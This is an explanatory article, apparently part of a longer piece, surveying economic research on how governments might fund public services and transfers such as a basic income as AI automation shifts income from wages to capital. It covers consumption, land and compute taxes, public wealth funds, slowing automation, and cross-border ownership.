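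In their model, private firms sell their products, and the state uses taxes to pay for public services such as schools, hospitals and defence. Capital initially does 54 percent of the tasks in the private sector and 22 percent of those in public services. In the benchmark scenario, automation raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points respectively, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price, and everyone who loses a task finds other work.

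The table shows what happens to each €100 of initial output if public services grow with demand. The amounts follow from the paper's tax rates and growth figures.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | €51.9 | €53.4 | 3% |
| Income from capital | €48.1 | €59.2 | 23% |
| Taxes on both | €28.6 | €31.3 | 9% |
| Spending on public services | €18.3 | €20.7 | 13% |

Output grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit widens by 0.87 percentage points of value added (roughly GDP before taxes on products). Nearly all of the increase comes from tax revenue growing more slowly than the economy. The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points, because wages rise by only 2.8 percent and machines also do some of the work in public services.

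If the government provides exactly the same services as before, the deficit instead falls by 1.54 points, because the economy outgrows the cost of its schools and hospitals. But private consumption rises by 17 percent while patients and pupils get nothing extra, and voters might not accept that for long. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3 percent that people would want.

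Automating public services faster makes them cheaper, but it also moves more income to lightly taxed capital. In the benchmark, the lost tax revenue slightly outweighs the savings in all but two EU countries. The gap between the tax rates on labour and capital has a larger effect on the deficit. In Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points, the deficit worsens by 1.43 points, compared with 0.41 in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7.

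Bastani and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. A 5-point shift is about as large as the fall in the labour share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. The scenarios leave out unemployment, which would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. On the other hand, they assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2 points of value added, more than enough to cover the wider deficit. But the incomes of people who live on those benefits would then fall behind everyone else's.

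### Which taxes could replace taxes on wages

Raising the tax on wages works only while wages are a large part of income. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay, Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of GDP, is

s / (1 + ε × s)

With ε at 0.5 and a labour share of 60 percent, the maximum revenue is 46 percent of GDP. If the labour share fell to 20 percent, the maximum would be 18 percent, less than the 25 percent American governments collect now. Reaching it would take a tax rate of 91 percent.

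While people still consume most of what the economy makes, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, because a tax on the return to saving takes a larger share the longer someone saves. A woman who invests $1,000 at 5 percent for 30 years ends up with $4,322. If the state takes 30 percent of each year's return, she ends up with $2,807, or 35 percent less. A 25 percent tax on purchases takes a fifth of what she spends, whether she spends it now or in 30 years, so it gives her no reason to save less. Unlike a wage tax, it also reaches people who live on wealth they already have.

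American consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a tax of 14.7 percent on it could fund the $12,000 payment. Someone with no other income would pay that tax too, so her $12,000 would buy only what $10,460 bought before. The government would have to raise both the payment and the tax to make up the difference.

Other economists are more willing to tax capital. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* that workers would vote for a system that, in the long run, taxes capital at a higher rate than labour to fund a partial UBI. Korinek and Lockwood's argument against capital taxes assumes, among other things, that nobody has trouble borrowing. They accept that taxing ordinary returns becomes worthwhile if evasion or administrative costs limit how much a consumption tax can raise.

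The case for taxing land is stronger, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land. If a landlord already charges as much as tenants will pay, he can't pass the tax on to them. A land tax could also recover some of what landlords would gain if a UBI pushed up rents. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and monopolies, which can all earn their owners more than was needed to get them to invest. In practice it is hard to tell an excess profit from a reward for risk. An AI company that earns 40 percent a year after a decade of losses may have a monopoly, or its investors may have taken a risk that lost money for most others.

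Taxes on robots and compute have the opposite weakness. A tax on a bakery's automatic oven encourages the baker to keep a worse one, whereas a tax on bread doesn't affect her choice of oven. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when households buy them but not when businesses use them to produce other goods and services. *Position* (2026) urges researchers to study taxes on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A token tax on a household's chatbot would work like an ordinary sales tax, but the same tax on a hospital's diagnostic system would make treatment more expensive.

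Some economists would accept that loss to protect workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs. A robot tax can also encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers rather than replace them, though Korinek and Lockwood note that this stops being useful once labour has lost most of its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that taxes on hardware, such as chips and robots, have different effects from taxes on AI software.

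A consumption tax would fail if the owners of AI reinvested nearly everything they earned. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose that people take a share of the AI capital itself each year. In their simplest model, the best share equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If $100 trillion of AI capital grew to $120 trillion in a year, people would receive $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion to grow. Under another standard assumption about how people value future consumption, the share rises to 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can still collect the tax from whoever controls the machines.

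According to an editor's note to *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper's advice to delay taxes on compute suits AI companies, but the argument for leaving business equipment untaxed dates from 1971 and applies equally to other equipment, such as ovens.

### Public funds and shares for everyone

A country could make its citizens owners of the machines instead of taxing the owners every year. A public wealth fund would hold shares and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, it would need $81 trillion, about two and a half years of GDP, to pay every American adult $12,000 a year.

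Suppose the government invested 1 percent of today's GDP, or $330 billion, in a fund every year for 20 years. If AI proved disappointing and the fund returned 5 percent a year, it would reach $10.9 trillion, and paying out 4 percent of that would give each adult about $1,600 a year. If AI transformed the economy and the fund returned 15 percent, it would reach $33.8 trillion and could pay out 10 percent, or about $12,500 per adult, while continuing to grow. Korinek and Lockwood value the fund as insurance, since returns would probably be highest when AI had replaced the most workers. The fund would give little protection to people who lose their wages in the first few years.

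Sam Altman proposed a faster way to build such a fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund each year. Altman estimated that these would be worth about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming American companies and land roughly doubled in value.

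A company with no profits could still pay Altman's tax in shares. But the tax falls on ordinary returns as well as exceptional ones. It would take half the return of an investor who earns 5 percent a year and a sixth of the return of one who earns 15 percent. After 27 years, the original shareholders would own half of the company. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to capital taxes therefore applies to Altman's tax on companies but not to his tax on land.

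*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to give the public part-ownership of generative AI firms through equity taxes. Companies could also sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptionally large profits. Signing costs nothing while profits are small, so the value of these clauses depends on whether anyone can enforce them later.

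Under what Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital, people would own the shares themselves. That would make it harder for a government to cut the dividend in a bad year, but people short of money, such as a displaced programmer with a mortgage to pay, may sell their shares and lose the income from them. Altman's version would reduce this problem by giving people new shares every year.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people already own enough, because full automation would make the world so rich that even small holdings would pay for a comfortable retirement. They expect welfare spending to look after those who own nothing. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible, and which therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that automation will turn out well. The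 essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

Data on who owns assets don't support the first half of the claim. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58 percent of American families owned shares, directly or through retirement accounts, and that half of those families held less than about $52,000 worth. If share prices rose tenfold along with GDP, a family with $52,000 in shares would have $520,000, which would bring in $26,000 a year at 5 percent. Only about 29 percent of families would get that much or more, and 42 percent would get nothing. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of households owns about 1 percent of all shares and the richest tenth owns nearly nine-tenths.

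About two-thirds of families own their homes, but a rise in a home's value gives the owner no money for food unless they sell it or let a room. A displaced worker could also run out of assets before the boom arrives, since savings of $52,000 last only a little over four years at $1,000 a month.

The second half of the claim is better supported. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue grew as fast, the United States could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would be affordable, at about $40 trillion, or 12 percent of the larger GDP. But revenue would grow that fast only if governments raised taxes on capital as wages disappeared, which would depend on politics. Prosperity for most people without much property therefore depends on transfers.

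### Slowing automation down

A government could also give workers more time to find new jobs. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model an economy in which a new technology can do some jobs more cheaply than people, and displaced workers find better jobs only gradually. Until they do, their pay equals the cost of the machine that could replace them. If a machine can do a clerk's work for $20 an hour, she earns $20. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises both its cost and her pay to $22.

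A small tax of this kind does little damage. It deters only firms that would have saved less than $2 an hour by automating, while every clerk still in the job gains $2. The government can also share out the revenue. A larger tax deters automation that would have saved more, so each further increase does more damage.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to American routine jobs, such as data entry and welding. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year, so about three-quarters were still in the same kind of work after ten years. Their incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on the machines from 1985 to 1995, then gradually lowered to 1 percent in 2020 at the earliest. It would have eliminated these workers' overall losses and might have left them slightly better off than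 without the machines.

Paying displaced workers directly would be even better than taxing machines if officials could identify those workers, because it wouldn't discourage anyone from using machines. American experience with trade suggests that identifying them is difficult. For every dollar of earnings that workers lost to foreign competition, payments from the programme meant to compensate them rose by less than one cent. A tax on machines helps those who remain in the affected jobs without anyone having to apply.

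This argument does not support slowing invention. If a better machine arrives five years late, clerks keep their higher pay for longer, but the economy loses everything the machine would have saved in that time, and the delay raises no revenue to share. Lehr and Restrepo find no overall gain from slower technological progress in either the automation of routine jobs or the growth of Chinese imports.

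Their case for a temporary tax assumes that displaced workers eventually move into better-paid jobs. That was plausible in 1985, when computers could do only routine work. If AI takes over most kinds of work within a couple of decades, a clerk who gets ten more years to retrain may find that the job she was training for has been automated too.

Korinek and Suh consider lasting limits on automation, in which societies could reserve "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, for people even after machines can do them. With enough reserved work, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising even when full automation was technically possible. Korinek and Suh see two ways these limits could erode. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending defendants to a biased person. And if robots became hard to distinguish from people,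 nobody could easily tell whether a human still held a reserved job.

They also calculate the pace of automation that makes wages grow fastest in their scenario where machines could do every task within 20 years. The government wouldn't intervene for the first 14 years, because the technology would advance slowly enough. After that, it would let firms automate only a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year, 9 percent with the settings they use. Wages would then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

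Restricting automation reduces output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. Output would still grow, so people wouldn't get poorer, but they would give up enormous wealth to protect their wages. Suppose the restricted economy produced 5 percent of what it could. Without the restrictions, a 5 percent tax on output would raise as much as the entire restricted economy produced.

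A country that could rely on its government to collect that tax and share the revenue would do much better to automate and pay transfers. Permanent limits on automation make sense only for people who doubt the transfers would last and would rather keep jobs that give them some bargaining power. A delay of a few years is easier to defend because it sacrifices little and gives governments time to set up a fund or a new tax.

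### When owners and workers live in different countries

All these remedies are harder to apply when foreigners own the machines. Bastani and colleagues repeat their EU benchmark assuming that foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. If governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit worsens by 2.9 points of value added, even with no growth in public services. The profits go to owners abroad, who don't pay European income tax or spend the money in European shops.

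If governments instead tax profits where the capital is used, the deficit worsens by only 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 points when they stay fixed. This is fairly easy to do for a robot in a Slovak factory, but harder for an AI system that runs in a Texan data centre and does the accounts of a firm in Bratislava, because the seller can report its profit elsewhere. A sales tax on AI services used by European households avoids that problem because it depends on where the customer lives.

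Countries that export the work AI replaces are in a worse position, and Korinek lists global disparities in AI capabilities among the main challenges for economic policy. Suppose a call centre in Manila employs 1,000 people at $6,000 a year to answer calls from an American company's customers. If the company switches to AI, the Philippines loses $6 million a year in wages. The savings go to the company, its customers and the AI provider. The Philippines can't collect a share of them through a consumption tax, because the customers are in America, or through a tax on compute if the data centre is elsewhere.

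The Philippines could in principle buy shares in the companies that gain from automation. Cross-border ownership is already common. Foreigners held $70.49 trillion of claims on the United States at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, while Americans held $42.96 trillion of assets abroad. But only people and governments with savings can buy such assets. To pay each of its roughly 75 million adults $1,000 a year at a 4 percent payout, the Philippines would need a fund of about $1.9 trillion, around four times its GDP. Without such a fund, its displaced workers would depend on foreign aid or a share of other countries' taxes, and American voters would have no obligation to approve either.

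Slowing automation in one country also has limits, because capital may move abroad, as Ricardo warned about machinery. A tax on welding robots in French factories would protect French welders only until customers bought parts welded by robots abroad, unless France also taxed those imports. Carers are easier to protect, because a machine in another country can't lift a patient in Lyon out of bed. National limits would therefore work best for care and other local services, and worst for programming and call-centre work, which AI can already do from anywhere.
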